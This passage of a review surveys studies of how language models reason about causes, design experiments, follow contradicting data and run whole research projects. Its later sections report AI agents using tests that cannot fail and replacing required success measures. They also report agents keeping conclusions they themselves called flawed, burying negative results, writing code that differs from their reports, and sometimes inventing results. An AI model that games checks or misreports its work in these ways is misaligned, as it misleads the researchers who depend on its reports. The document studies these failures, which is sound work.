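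Neither study included the strongest models of 2026, which do much better when they are told what to look for.

### Caution that disappears when someone asks for advice

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, working paper, June 2026) gave four models six business scenarios in which a correlation had more than one plausible explanation. In one, firms that adopted AI agents held fewer meetings. The agents might have reduced meetings, but the firms might equally have adopted them as part of an existing effort to cut meetings.

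Okumura gave each model the same statistics with two different prompts. In one, he asked it to examine the data "academically and logically from the perspective of causal relationships". In the other, he asked what management should do, with the answer in a form suitable for presentation at a meeting. He counted an answer as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder. In a separate run, after the model gave its advice, he asked it to reconsider the judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships".

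| Model | Cautious when examining the data | Cautious when advising | Cautious after reconsidering the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

Almost all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to introduce AI. In the other five scenarios, the user had a course of action in mind and wanted a recommendation or a way to justify it, and only one of the 200 answers was cautious.

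Okumura attributes the difference to the practical setting, but the models were also told to think about causes in the first request and not in the second, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. A better test would add an academic request that doesn't mention causes and a practical one that does. Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the answers, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of its grades and agreed with 90%, but all 50 were for one model's advice.

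The models often didn't use what they knew unless someone asked about it specifically, as in Yang and Wang's test with impossible beams. A manager who already suspects a confounder can ask about it, but one who hasn't thought of it needs the warning most and won't know to ask.

### Summaries that claim more than the study

A summary can also turn a limited finding into a general one. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes:

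- A statement about the participants, or a stated share of them, becomes a statement about a whole category of people.
- A result in the past tense ("the treatment reduced pain") moves into the present ("the treatment reduces pain").
- A description of a result becomes a recommendation.

The table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained at least one such broad conclusion. Twenty of the original abstracts did. Peters and Chin-Yee tested these models in March 2025.

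| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. In the models where users could change the temperature, which controls how random the output is, setting it to zero instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

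Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. They describe the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely to contain a broad conclusion, but the figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, which compares odds, not probabilities. If 20% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, about 55% of the models' summaries would, not 97%.

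Some of the changes are harmless. Scientists often use the present tense for a result they consider established, and the study didn't assess whether the broader conclusion was justified. Omitting limits on who took part matters more than changing the tense, because a doctor who reads that a drug "is effective" can't tell that the trial enrolled only adults under 65. Newer models have replaced all ten the study tested, so these results don't show how well current models summarise.

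The abstract may already overstate the result. In another preprint, *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly different sections of each article stated its main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than discussion sections, though this finding depends on a single model's ratings. A model that can read only the abstract therefore starts from the stronger version and may strengthen it further.

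### What a good experiment needs

Randomization makes two groups comparable at the start. A good experiment also has to keep them comparable and include enough observations to detect the effect.

A **control** is a comparison that shows what would have happened without the supposed cause. If patients recover after taking a drug, a control group shows how many would have recovered anyway. The best control differs from the treated group only in the thing under test, so researchers often give the control group a placebo, a dummy pill that looks the same.

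**Blinding** means hiding who received which treatment. Patients who know they are taking a new drug may report less pain because they expect it to work, and a doctor who knows may judge their recovery more generously. Randomization can't prevent this, because the difference arises after patients are assigned to treatments.

**Statistical power** depends on the size of the effect, the variability of the measurements and the number of observations. Researchers often express the effect in standard deviations, as Cohen's d. For two equal groups, the approximate number needed in each is:

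n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power. For a medium effect of d = 0.5, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.25 = 62.7, or 63 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the requirement, to 251 per group.

An experiment with only 10 per group has about 20% power to detect a medium effect (0.5 standard deviations), so about four in five such experiments would miss it. With groups this small, a difference must reach about 0.88 standard deviations to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate the true effect by at least 75%.

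A model can recite all of this and still not apply it when it has to plan an experiment.

### Agents that run their own experiments

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) tested 13 models on simulated systems whose causal structure is known exactly. Each system has an outcome and a set of variables with random names, so the model can't guess the answer from general knowledge. The model has a limited budget. Observing the system uses some of it, and setting chosen variables to two different values to compare the outcomes uses more. The model then has to name the variables that directly affect the outcome and estimate the size of each effect.

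The software randomly assigns each sample to one of the two settings, which prevents ordinary confounding. The difficulty is telling direct effects from indirect ones. Suppose exercise lowers blood pressure only by reducing weight. Changing how much people exercise will then change their blood pressure, but not if their weight is held fixed. In this benchmark, a controlled experiment varies one candidate cause and holds the others fixed.

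Claude Sonnet 4.6 could interpret controlled experiments but didn't run them. When it received data from a controlled experiment on every candidate cause, it named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. With the same amount of data from experiments that let the other variables change, it was right in 9 of 15, although it was free to run better experiments itself. In another test, it received the full map of causes and only had to estimate the effects, but it still ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts.

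Across all 13 models, Liu, Peng and colleagues attribute 94.5% of the errors to missing or inadequate evidence and the rest to misreading it. This figure partly reflects the scoring method, which assigns each error to the earliest step that went wrong, so an agent that never tested a variable isn't counted as misreading the result. The 14 correct answers out of 15 are more convincing evidence that Sonnet 4.6's main weakness is experimental design.

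Increasing the budget 125-fold raised the share of completely correct answers from 17% to 78%, because the agent tested more variables, not because it designed better experiments. At the smallest budget, 90% of the errors concerned variables the agent had never tested. At the largest, it had tested all of them, and 81% of the few remaining errors came from tests that didn't hold the other variables fixed. Such tests often give the right answer anyway, because many systems contain no indirect effects that could mislead the agent.

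The standard budget was large enough for the task. A fixed statistical procedure, which screens the variables and then runs one controlled comparison for each, found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 attempts.

Two changes led agents to run controlled experiments. The first limited how many samples they could buy at once to close to the number needed for a comparison with 80% power, which raised the share of completely correct answers from 21% to 64%. The agents had apparently been choosing their sample sizes badly and had too little budget left for other tests. The second added a five-step procedure to the prompt. Three models that had never run a controlled experiment began to do so and reached 87%, 73% and 40%.

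GPT-6 Astra needed no such help and got all 15 systems right, although with so few systems its true success rate could be as low as about 78%. Two other models also ran controlled experiments unprompted but were right only 60% and 53% of the time. Besides holding the other variables fixed, an agent has to test every candidate, with enough samples for each.

The benchmark leaves out much of what makes real experiments difficult, because all the relevant variables are visible and their effects are additive. An agent that does well on it might still miss a confounder that nobody measured. On the other hand, the random names keep the agent from using the knowledge a scientist would use to decide what to test first.

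### Experimental plans written by models

Other tests require only a written plan, and most of these are about machine learning. Controls in that field are usually baselines, which are existing methods that the new one has to beat, and ablations, which remove one part of a system to see whether performance drops.

In *AbGen* (2025), experts rated ablation plans from 1 to 5. Plans by human experts averaged 4.80, and those by the best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11. On soundness, the human raters gave the human plans 4.83 and DeepSeek's 4.11, but a model judge scored the two about equally, at 4.33 and 4.39.

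That is a reason to be cautious about a larger test that relies on a model judge. In the August 2026 preprint *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, Liu, Wu and colleagues gave seven models the research question and method from 300 published papers and asked them to plan the experiments. The plans averaged 14.8 points out of 30. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest at 18.6, followed by GPT-5.2 at 18.2. The models were better at deciding which kinds of experiment to run than at choosing datasets, baselines and measures of success. Web search didn't help most of them, and GPT-5.2's score fell to 16.8 with it.

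GPT-5.2 was also the judge, and it compared each plan with the experiments in the original paper, so a model could lose points for choosing a different but equally suitable dataset. This may partly explain the weakness in choosing datasets and baselines, because there are usually many acceptable choices, whereas almost every machine-learning paper needs a main experiment and some ablations.

### Recognising an unsound proposal

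A researcher who spots a bad design early can avoid running a useless experiment. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can generate ideas fluently, run the code reliably and release everything, yet still produce a study that could never have tested its hypothesis.

In the preprint *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models could recognise such designs. They extracted 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to the ICLR conference and removed the results. They labelled each proposal sound or unsound using the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers had given the paper. They left out papers with middling scores or too much disagreement between reviewers, which should make the test easier than ordinary screening.

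The models judged every proposal twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a strict one that told them to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong.

| Model | Unsound rejected, neutral | Sound approved, neutral | Unsound rejected, strict | Sound approved, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 95% | 94% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 97% | 72% | 66% |
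| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 96% | 89% | 36% |
| Average of all 12 | 26% | 92% | 80% | 36% |

With the neutral prompt, the models approved 74% of the unsound proposals on average. The strict prompt reduced this to 20%, but the models then rejected most of the sound proposals too. To measure how well a model told the two apart, we can add the percentage of sound proposals it approved to the percentage of unsound proposals it rejected. A model that guessed would total about 100, however strict it was. The average total was 118 with the neutral prompt and 116 with the strict one, so the strict prompt didn't make the models better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did improve, from 125 to 139, while GPT-5.4 got worse because it rejected every proposal.

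Reviewers had seen the full papers, so their scores may reflect disappointing results that the models weren't shown. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results, one researcher per proposal. With the neutral prompt, the models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

The published percentages allow a rough comparison between the researchers and the models if the reviewers' scores are taken as correct. The researchers rejected about 92% of the unsound proposals, and GPT-5.4 with the neutral prompt rejected 73%. Of the sound proposals, the researchers approved 58% and GPT-5.4 approved 56%. The researchers were clearly better at catching unsound designs, but they also rejected many proposals that the reviewers considered sound. Some such disagreement is unavoidable when the results are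 missing.

The models do detect glaring faults. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It is worse at detecting subtler flaws, such as an unfair baseline. None of the 12 models tested is among the strongest available in late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

### Biology and medicine

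There is little evidence about how well language models write or review protocols for laboratory experiments and clinical trials. The tests of written plans and proposals described here all concern machine learning, where repeating an experiment is often cheap and blinding seldom matters. These tests don't show whether a model would include a placebo group, blind the assessors, or object to a study with 10 animals per group when it needs 63.

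Claude Opus 5.5 found planted errors in clinical trial reports, which is encouraging, but it was reviewing finished reports rather than designing trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results show that a model can interpret a controlled experiment correctly and still fail to run one unprompted. Researchers could test whether the same is true in medicine by mixing trial protocols written by models with ones written by people, then asking specialists who don't know which are which to grade them for missing controls, likely confounders and sample size.

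## Do language models follow data that contradict what they expect?

When a dataset contradicts a well-known fact, current models often give the well-known answer anyway, sometimes after noticing that the data don't support it. Ordinary tests rarely reveal this, because the well-known answer is usually correct. An agent that remembers the published result gets full marks, as does one that analyses the data properly, and a reader may not be able to tell them apart from their explanations. To distinguish them, a tester has to change the data and see whether the answer changes.

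### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, October 2026 preprint) tested this with single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in thousands of individual cells. Zhang and Li took multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on the conclusions of published studies. They found 22 that a single calculation on the supplied data could settle, then dropped four because the data didn't support the benchmark's answer.

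For each of the other 18 questions, Zhang and Li specified the calculation in advance as a reference statistic. If the question asks which gene marks a certain type of cell, the statistic is each gene's average activity in those cells minus its average activity in all the others. They then made three new versions of the data:

- With the evidence intact, the cells and genes are in a different order and the samples have new names, but the statistic supports the same answer.
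- With the evidence withdrawn, a gene or a group of cells that the calculation needs is missing, so the data no longer settle the question.
- With the evidence reversed, two genes have swapped values, for example, and the statistic supports a different answer.

They recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. During development, one agent had discovered a swap from a file name left in a header, so they also rewrote all the files, including the originals, with the same program.

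*Evidence-grounded accuracy* is the share of runs in which the agent answers correctly on the original data, when the evidence is missing either changes its answer or says the data are insufficient, and when the evidence is reversed gives the newly supported answer.

One question asks which gene identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, a standard marker. After Zhang and Li deleted this gene from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left". This answer earned full marks on the benchmark. In the reversed version, Zhang and Li swapped PECAM1's values with those of PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, and Opus 5.5 still answered PECAM1 in all three runs. On the original data, all 16 runs across all the agents got this question right, but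 only three were evidence-grounded, all by the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The table shows the results for all 18 questions, with three runs per question.

| Model | Correct with the data | Correct without any data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
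| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% with the data and 83% without, so access to the data added only 12 points. Their evidence-grounded accuracy averaged 41%. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the drop, because answers on the intact version matched the original answers as often as two runs on the same file matched each other.

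The figures for individual models are imprecise because there were only 18 questions. The 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 follows reversed data runs from 39% to 80%. Haiku's lead is also partly an artefact of the scoring, because it sometimes got credit for changing its answer when the evidence was missing, even though it didn't mention the gap. If models have to mention the gap to get credit, they all score between 17% and 28%.

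### Memory or the answer format?

The test with missing evidence is somewhat unfair to the agents because they had to choose an option, and choosing by elimination can be reasonable. With PECAM1 removed, an agent could still check that none of the other three genes marked endothelial cells. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the Claude agents chose it in 57% of the runs with missing evidence and never on the original data. Their credit for the old answer fell from 77% to 31%, so the answer format caused much of this failure.

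Reversed evidence is a better test because the data support one of the options. The Claude agents chose the supported option in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%. The extra option made little difference in these runs.

To test whether prior knowledge was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in both the data and the question with a meaningless code. This was possible for ten questions. The table shows the averages for the Claude agents.

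| | Real gene names | Coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with the data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents could therefore do the analysis, and they usually accepted its result when they didn't recognise the genes. The test used only ten questions, though, and Zhang and Li point out that coding the names removes other clues as well. One result also fits the explanation poorly. With real names, the agents followed reversed data about as often on questions they could answer from memory (62%) as on the others (57%). But the two groups of questions may differ in other ways, so comparing the same questions with and without names gives stronger evidence.

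Four simulated genetics problems, which had no published answer for the agent to remember, produced a different kind of failure. In one, the correct value was 2.40 and Opus 5.5 estimated 1.87. After Zhang and Li swapped the patients and the controls, the correct value became −2.40 and the estimate became −1.87. The agent followed the change in the data exactly, but its analysis was too inaccurate to pass either time.

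Model judges usually didn't reward agents for following the data. When Opus 5.5 graded with the original answer key, it scored a run that followed reversed data higher than one that ignored them only about 12% of the time. This rose to 83% when the instructions stated that matching the key wasn't enough. A developer who trained a model using the judge without that instruction could therefore teach the model to ignore surprising data.

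### Worlds with altered physical laws

In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, a September preprint, Chauhan (2026) asked an agent running in Claude Code to work out a formula, rather than answer a multiple-choice question, which would let it recall a name. The experiment uses pairs of simulated worlds called "synthetic universes". In one pair, gravity weakens with the square of the distance in the first world, as in Newton's theory, and with the distance to the power 2.3 in the other. Other pairs alter the behaviour of springs, pendulums and drag. The agent receives a table of observations with neutral variable names, so nothing labels the problem as gravity.

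Chauhan scored each reported law on two tests. A law passed the prediction test if it predicted the rest of the motion and a new trajectory with no more than 10% error, and it passed the recovery test if it had the right form.

| Altered law | Predicted new data | Recovered the law |
|---|---|---|
| Drag | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Gravity | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Spring | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Three other types | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

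Only two of the 20 runs passed both tests. In the altered drag world, resistance grows as speed to the power 1.6. In one run, the agent's fit gave a power of about 1.54, but it reported ordinary drag, proportional to speed, because that was simpler. The wrong law predicted the new data with errors of about 2% and 8%, so it would have passed a test of prediction alone.

In the gravity task, by contrast, the agent followed the data, although few laws can be more familiar to a language model than Newton's. In one run it noticed that the long axis of the orbit was slowly rotating, which wouldn't happen to a lone body orbiting under Newton's law. It rejected Newton's exponent of 2 and arrived at about 2.30. Most of the correct gravity laws the agent found still failed the prediction test, perhaps because small errors in their other numbers built up over several orbits.

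Chauhan doesn't claim that pretraining causes the failures. Only 22 of the 60 planned runs have a grade, and only two of those used an unaltered law as a control. Without more controls, nobody can tell whether the agent struggles because the law is unfamiliar or because the problem is hard. Chauhan also hasn't finished checking whether the observations contain enough information to distinguish each altered law from the familiar one. And the choice of ordinary drag may reflect a general preference for simple formulas, which scientists share.

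### Anomalies that point to a new rule

In a 2025 study by Ding and Li, language models in simulated discovery settings could extend known results step by step but consistently failed to detect anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues, who describe the study, blame the training data, because published papers seldom mention the failed experiments and discarded ideas behind a result. Another possibility is that models detect the anomalies but don't act on them.

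Li, Chen and colleagues found some evidence that small models follow data that contradict what they expect, in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (preprint, 10 November 2026). Their task has 16 numbered positions, each labelled 0 or 1. Usually, positions below a cut-off are labelled 0 and the rest are labelled 1. Sometimes the true rule is an interval, so the labels return to 0 above a second cut-off. Each observed label has an 8% chance of being wrong.

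Suppose every label fits a cut-off at 4 except the one at position 15, which has twice been 0. Position 15 could be an isolated exception, or the 1s could end at position 14. If they end there, position 16, which nobody has observed yet, should also be 0.

To measure the response to such anomalies, Li and colleagues gave each model two sets of observations that fit every simple cut-off rule equally well. In one set, the anomalies were at the top end, where an interval explains all of them. In the other, they were in places where no interval does. The researchers then compared the model's predictions for an unseen position and calculated:

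response = (shift in the model's log-odds) / (shift in the log-odds from an exact Bayesian calculation)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds the model gives to the interval rule's prediction. A response of 1 means that the pattern affects the model's prediction as much as it affects the exact calculation, and 0 means that it has no effect on the model's prediction.

With three anomalous positions, the 14 models tested had responses between 0.09 and 0.43. Bayesian predictors had responses above 0.80, even when they started by giving the interval rule only a 0.5% chance, so a strong but rational preference for the familiar rule can't explain the models' weak response. The models were adjusting the familiar rule instead of switching to one that fit the pattern. They also changed their predictions at positions far from the anomalies, as though the old cut-off had moved.

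In a related test, 13 of the models could pay to start using the richer set of rules. When paying was the best choice, each model's predictions had already moved towards the interval rule in 53% to 65% of cases, yet ten of the models never paid at any of these points. This resembles Opus 5.5 reporting the missing gene and answering PECAM1 anyway. When Li and colleagues told three models how much the richer rules would improve the predictions and let them reason at length, the models weighed the benefit against the price roughly correctly, but they lacked their own estimate of the benefit.

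The 14 models are successive training stages of three open-weight families, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The results therefore don't show how Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would respond. Small networks that Li and colleagues trained on the task learned to make the decision almost optimally, so this type of network can learn to do this.

### Using surprise to search for discoveries

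A scaffold can deliberately look for anomalies that models may otherwise pass over. AutoDiscovery, a system from 2025, proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them with code, using *Bayesian surprise* to decide where to search next. Before each test, it prompts a language model several times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, and scores the answers from 0 ("definitely false") to 1 ("definitely true"). It repeats this after the test and compares the averages. If the average rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the surprise is 0.5. Large surprises direct the search towards similar hypotheses.

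AutoDiscovery's developers identified a flaw in this method in a June 2026 preprint, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues). The system always starts from the model's original belief and ignores what the search has already found. Suppose it discovers that a certain fish grows larger in warm lakes. The system may then count the hypothesis that the fish is smaller in cold lakes as another surprise, although the earlier result already implies it.

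The researchers therefore showed the belief model, GPT-5 mini, the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its initial belief. The number of surprises in a run of 200 hypotheses fell by a net 37%, from about 85 to 53. About 54% of the original surprises disappeared, but new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared, so earlier findings sometimes moved the model's belief in the wrong direction.

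Human experts also judged some of the surprises redundant, though fewer than one would expect from the headline figure. They agreed that earlier findings would have been informative for 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

On its own, using the corrected measure as the search's reward barely changed the number of real surprises. It rose by 31% when Agarwal and colleagues also made the system skip hypotheses that earlier results already predicted and favour hypotheses unlike the ones it had tested.

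Even the corrected measure only shows how far a result is from what the model expected. A mislabelled column or a bug in the test code can produce a result as surprising as a discovery, so someone still has to find the cause.

### How much should a result change a belief?

Bayesian surprise measures how far a belief moved, but not how far it should have moved. The standard way to express the strength of a result is the Bayes factor. This is how many times more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and it multiplies the odds of the hypothesis. The *weight of evidence* puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibans:

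weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(Bayes factor)

Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, three roughly double them, and negative values reduce them. On this scale, the new belief is the old belief plus the weight of the evidence. Starting from a probability of 50%, a result worth 10 decibans raises it to about 91%, and a second, independent result of the same weight raises it to about 99%.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) used this scale to test models on real biological results. A typical hypothesis is that a drug raises the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and states a probability after each one. If its updates are the right size, an update of 10 decibans should correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds that the hypothesis is true.

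The models overreacted. The worst was Qwen3, an open-weight model, when it answered without reasoning first. Its updates were about eight times too large, so an update of 10 decibans corresponded to a real change of only 1.3 decibans, which multiplies the odds by about 1.35. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less. A version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues trained on this task made updates of nearly the right size. Some of the apparent overreaction is random variation in the models' stated probabilities from one attempt to the next.

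The models also misjudged which results were relevant. They all gave too little weight to results for other drugs that work the same way as the one in the hypothesis. All except the specially trained version gave too much weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects across the genome.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three-quarters of the time, but their Brier scores were 0.277 and 0.288, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Their probabilities were generally too low. This may partly reflect sensible expectations, since only about one in ten drug and gene-knockout measurements in the source data show an effect, whereas Igoe and colleagues selected hypotheses so that half were true. On genetic associations, where the source catalogue mostly lists positive findings, Opus 5 scored a better 0.20.

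Differences in prior knowledge may explain why models kept relying on PECAM1 but overreacted to single results in other tests. Textbooks describe PECAM1 as a marker of endothelial cells, whereas few sources discuss what one drug does to one gene in one cell line. This explanation is a guess, because the tests used different questions and mostly different models.

### When the data deserve distrust

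A model is right to hold to prior knowledge when the data are bad, and real datasets do contain swapped columns and mislabelled samples. Zhang and Li's reversed files are themselves corrupted data. In one, they moved the activity of RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells, to the cone cells. The question also called RHO "the rod opsin gene". Sonnet 5 found that RHO was far more active in cones, concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated", and answered rods. Sonnet was right that the column was wrong, but its answer counted as a failure to follow the evidence.

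Evidence-grounded accuracy therefore falls when agents distrust the data for good reason, as well as when they blindly recall the old answer. Zhang and Li give two reasons to think justified distrust explains only a small part of their results. In most runs where agents kept the old answer, they never mentioned a conflict. And when the edit changed only the proportions of cell types, which would not seem biologically strange, agents followed the data in only 67% of runs. Zhang and Li also object that agents doubted only the measurements that contradicted the expected answer.

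A surprising measurement deserves more distrust when it contradicts a firmer expectation. Suppose one column in 1,000 is mislabelled, a textbook fact like the one about RHO has a one in a million chance of being wrong, and either error would explain the strange reading equally well. A mislabelled column is then about 1,000 times more likely. But if the expectation is only a hunch, wrong one time in ten, the hunch is about 100 times more likely to be at fault than the column, and a model that treats it like a textbook fact will reject good data.

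Further checks can settle many cases that this calculation leaves open:

- Look for something in the same data with a known answer. If other rod genes are also most active in the cones, the cell labels are probably swapped. If only RHO is out of place, the fault is more likely in its column.
- Repeat the measurement. In Li and colleagues' task, a random error will usually disappear, an isolated exception will return at the same position, and a new rule will affect neighbouring positions too.
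- Make an observation on which the explanations disagree. Position 16 can show whether position 15 is an exception or part of an interval. Position 2 can't, because both explanations predict the same label there.
- Check expected results as carefully as surprising ones. A mislabelled column that happens to confirm the textbook is just as wrong.

Software can help choose which observation to make. Igoe and colleagues used their trained model to calculate which experiment should reduce the model's uncertainty most. The first experiment chosen this way yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the one Opus 5 picked when simply asked. But they measured the information with the same model, which favours the experiments it selected. The method was only slightly better than Opus 5 at approaching the correct conclusion.

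An agent can also report what the data show separately from what it believes. If it writes "PAX7 has the endothelial pattern in this file, but the gene names may be swapped", a colleague knows what to check, but a multiple-choice test doesn't allow that answer. A fairer test would accept such answers. It would also include reversals in which all the related genes change consistently, so that an agent looking for signs of corruption would find none and have no good reason to reject the data.

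## What goes wrong when an AI agent runs a whole study?

Agents can now do most of the engineering in a computational study. They find the literature, write the code, fix crashes and finish the experiments. Their main weakness is that they often don't act on what they find. An agent may record a result that contradicts its conclusion and keep the conclusion, or describe a fatal flaw in its own paper and submit the paper unchanged. The newest models misreport their work less often, but they still fall short of what scientists ask of a finished study.

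### Evidence that agents gather and ignore

Ríos-García and colleagues ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight domains to study how they reach their answers, and reported the results in an April 2026 preprint. In four domains, the agent follows a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. In three, it has to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify a molecule from its spectra or the metal ions in a solution. The eighth, planning a chemical synthesis, falls in between. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each run in two simple scaffolds.

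The researchers then analysed the reasoning in 619 of the runs, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* Claude Sonnet 4.5 first labelled the steps in each record:

- hypothesis: the agent proposes an explanation
- test: it does something that could check the explanation
- evidence: it receives a result
- judgment: it interprets the result
- update: it changes a belief
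- commitment: it settles on an answer

In a second pass, Sonnet drew arrows between related steps, such as from a piece of evidence to the judgment it informed. Many faults then appear as missing arrows. For example, the agent ignored a result if no arrow leads from it to a later step, and a hypothesis is untested if no arrow connects it to a test.

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
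| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Ignored evidence at least once | 68% |
| Made a claim without testing it | 53% |
| Revised a belief after a result refuted it | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one run, Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule partly from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms occupy each kind of position. It proposed a molecule with an isopropyl group and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement had a signal from three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Two messages later it gave the isopropyl ester as its final answer, saying that simulations are approximate. Approximation might explain a small shift in the signal's position, but the count of six follows directly from the structure the agent had proposed.

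Not every pattern in the table is a fault. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to update, and some results don't matter. Agents ignored evidence more often in the procedural domains (82% of runs) than in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%), yet they generally succeeded more often at the procedural tasks. The 68% is therefore a poor measure of how often bad reasoning spoils a result. The study has no comparable figures for human chemists.

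One of the three models under test also did the labelling. In a check of 25 runs, its labels agreed with people's 95.7% of the time, while people agreed with one another 92.6% of the time. That is reassuring, though the sample was small. The models' age is a bigger limitation, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models have replaced all three.

### A hundred studies from idea to report

Newer models make similar mistakes on longer projects. Fei, Liu and colleagues built 100 tasks from published papers in seven fields for their August 2026 preprint, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. In each task, the agent was told what scientists already knew and what puzzle remained, but not how the paper had solved it. It then had to plan a study, carry it out, write a report and review its own work. Eight combinations of model and scaffold, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude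 Code, each attempted every task once.

A judging agent read the code, data and logs as well as the report, and looked for 45 kinds of failure. It found about 16 per run on average. The table shows some of the most common.

| Failure | Share of the 800 runs |
|---|---|
| The agent found a serious flaw in its work but left the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
| The report claimed too much and buried negative results | 78.1% |
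| The code did not do what the report described | 72.1% |
| The agent used a test that could not fail, or a similar shortcut | 69.0% |
| The agent replaced the required measure of success with another | 68.1% |

A test cannot fail if, for example, an agent generates artificial data from its own theory and then checks that the theory fits them.

An agent can identify a serious flaw in its study and still leave it in the final report. In one run, the agent had to test whether a simple model could forecast the energy demand of heating and cooling systems better than a neural network. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variation in demand, and the agent itself noted that more than 60% was typical. In its self-review, the agent called the neural-network baseline "almost certainly broken" and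 the main finding "uninterpretable". Yet it didn't retrain the network or add a simpler baseline, and it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

Another agent misjudged where to spend its effort. Its overall score was the average of its scores on six problems, one of which was −12.1. The agent correctly saw that this problem was dragging down the average, but after one unsuccessful attempt at it, the agent worked on a different problem and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This added 0.07 to the average, whereas halving the −12.1 would have added about 1.

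On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, about 85% of the judge's flags were right, and it found about 81% of the failures the experts had identified. Fei and colleagues are less confident about the failures that require interpreting an agent's reasoning, and the 82.5% figure belongs to that group. The agents also had fixed limits on time and computation, and the study didn't check how many failures occurred because an agent was running out of either.

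The judge found invented results in only three of 100 runs for each of the stronger models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, compared with 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. But unsupported conclusions were about equally common in all eight combinations.

### Open problems from working scientists

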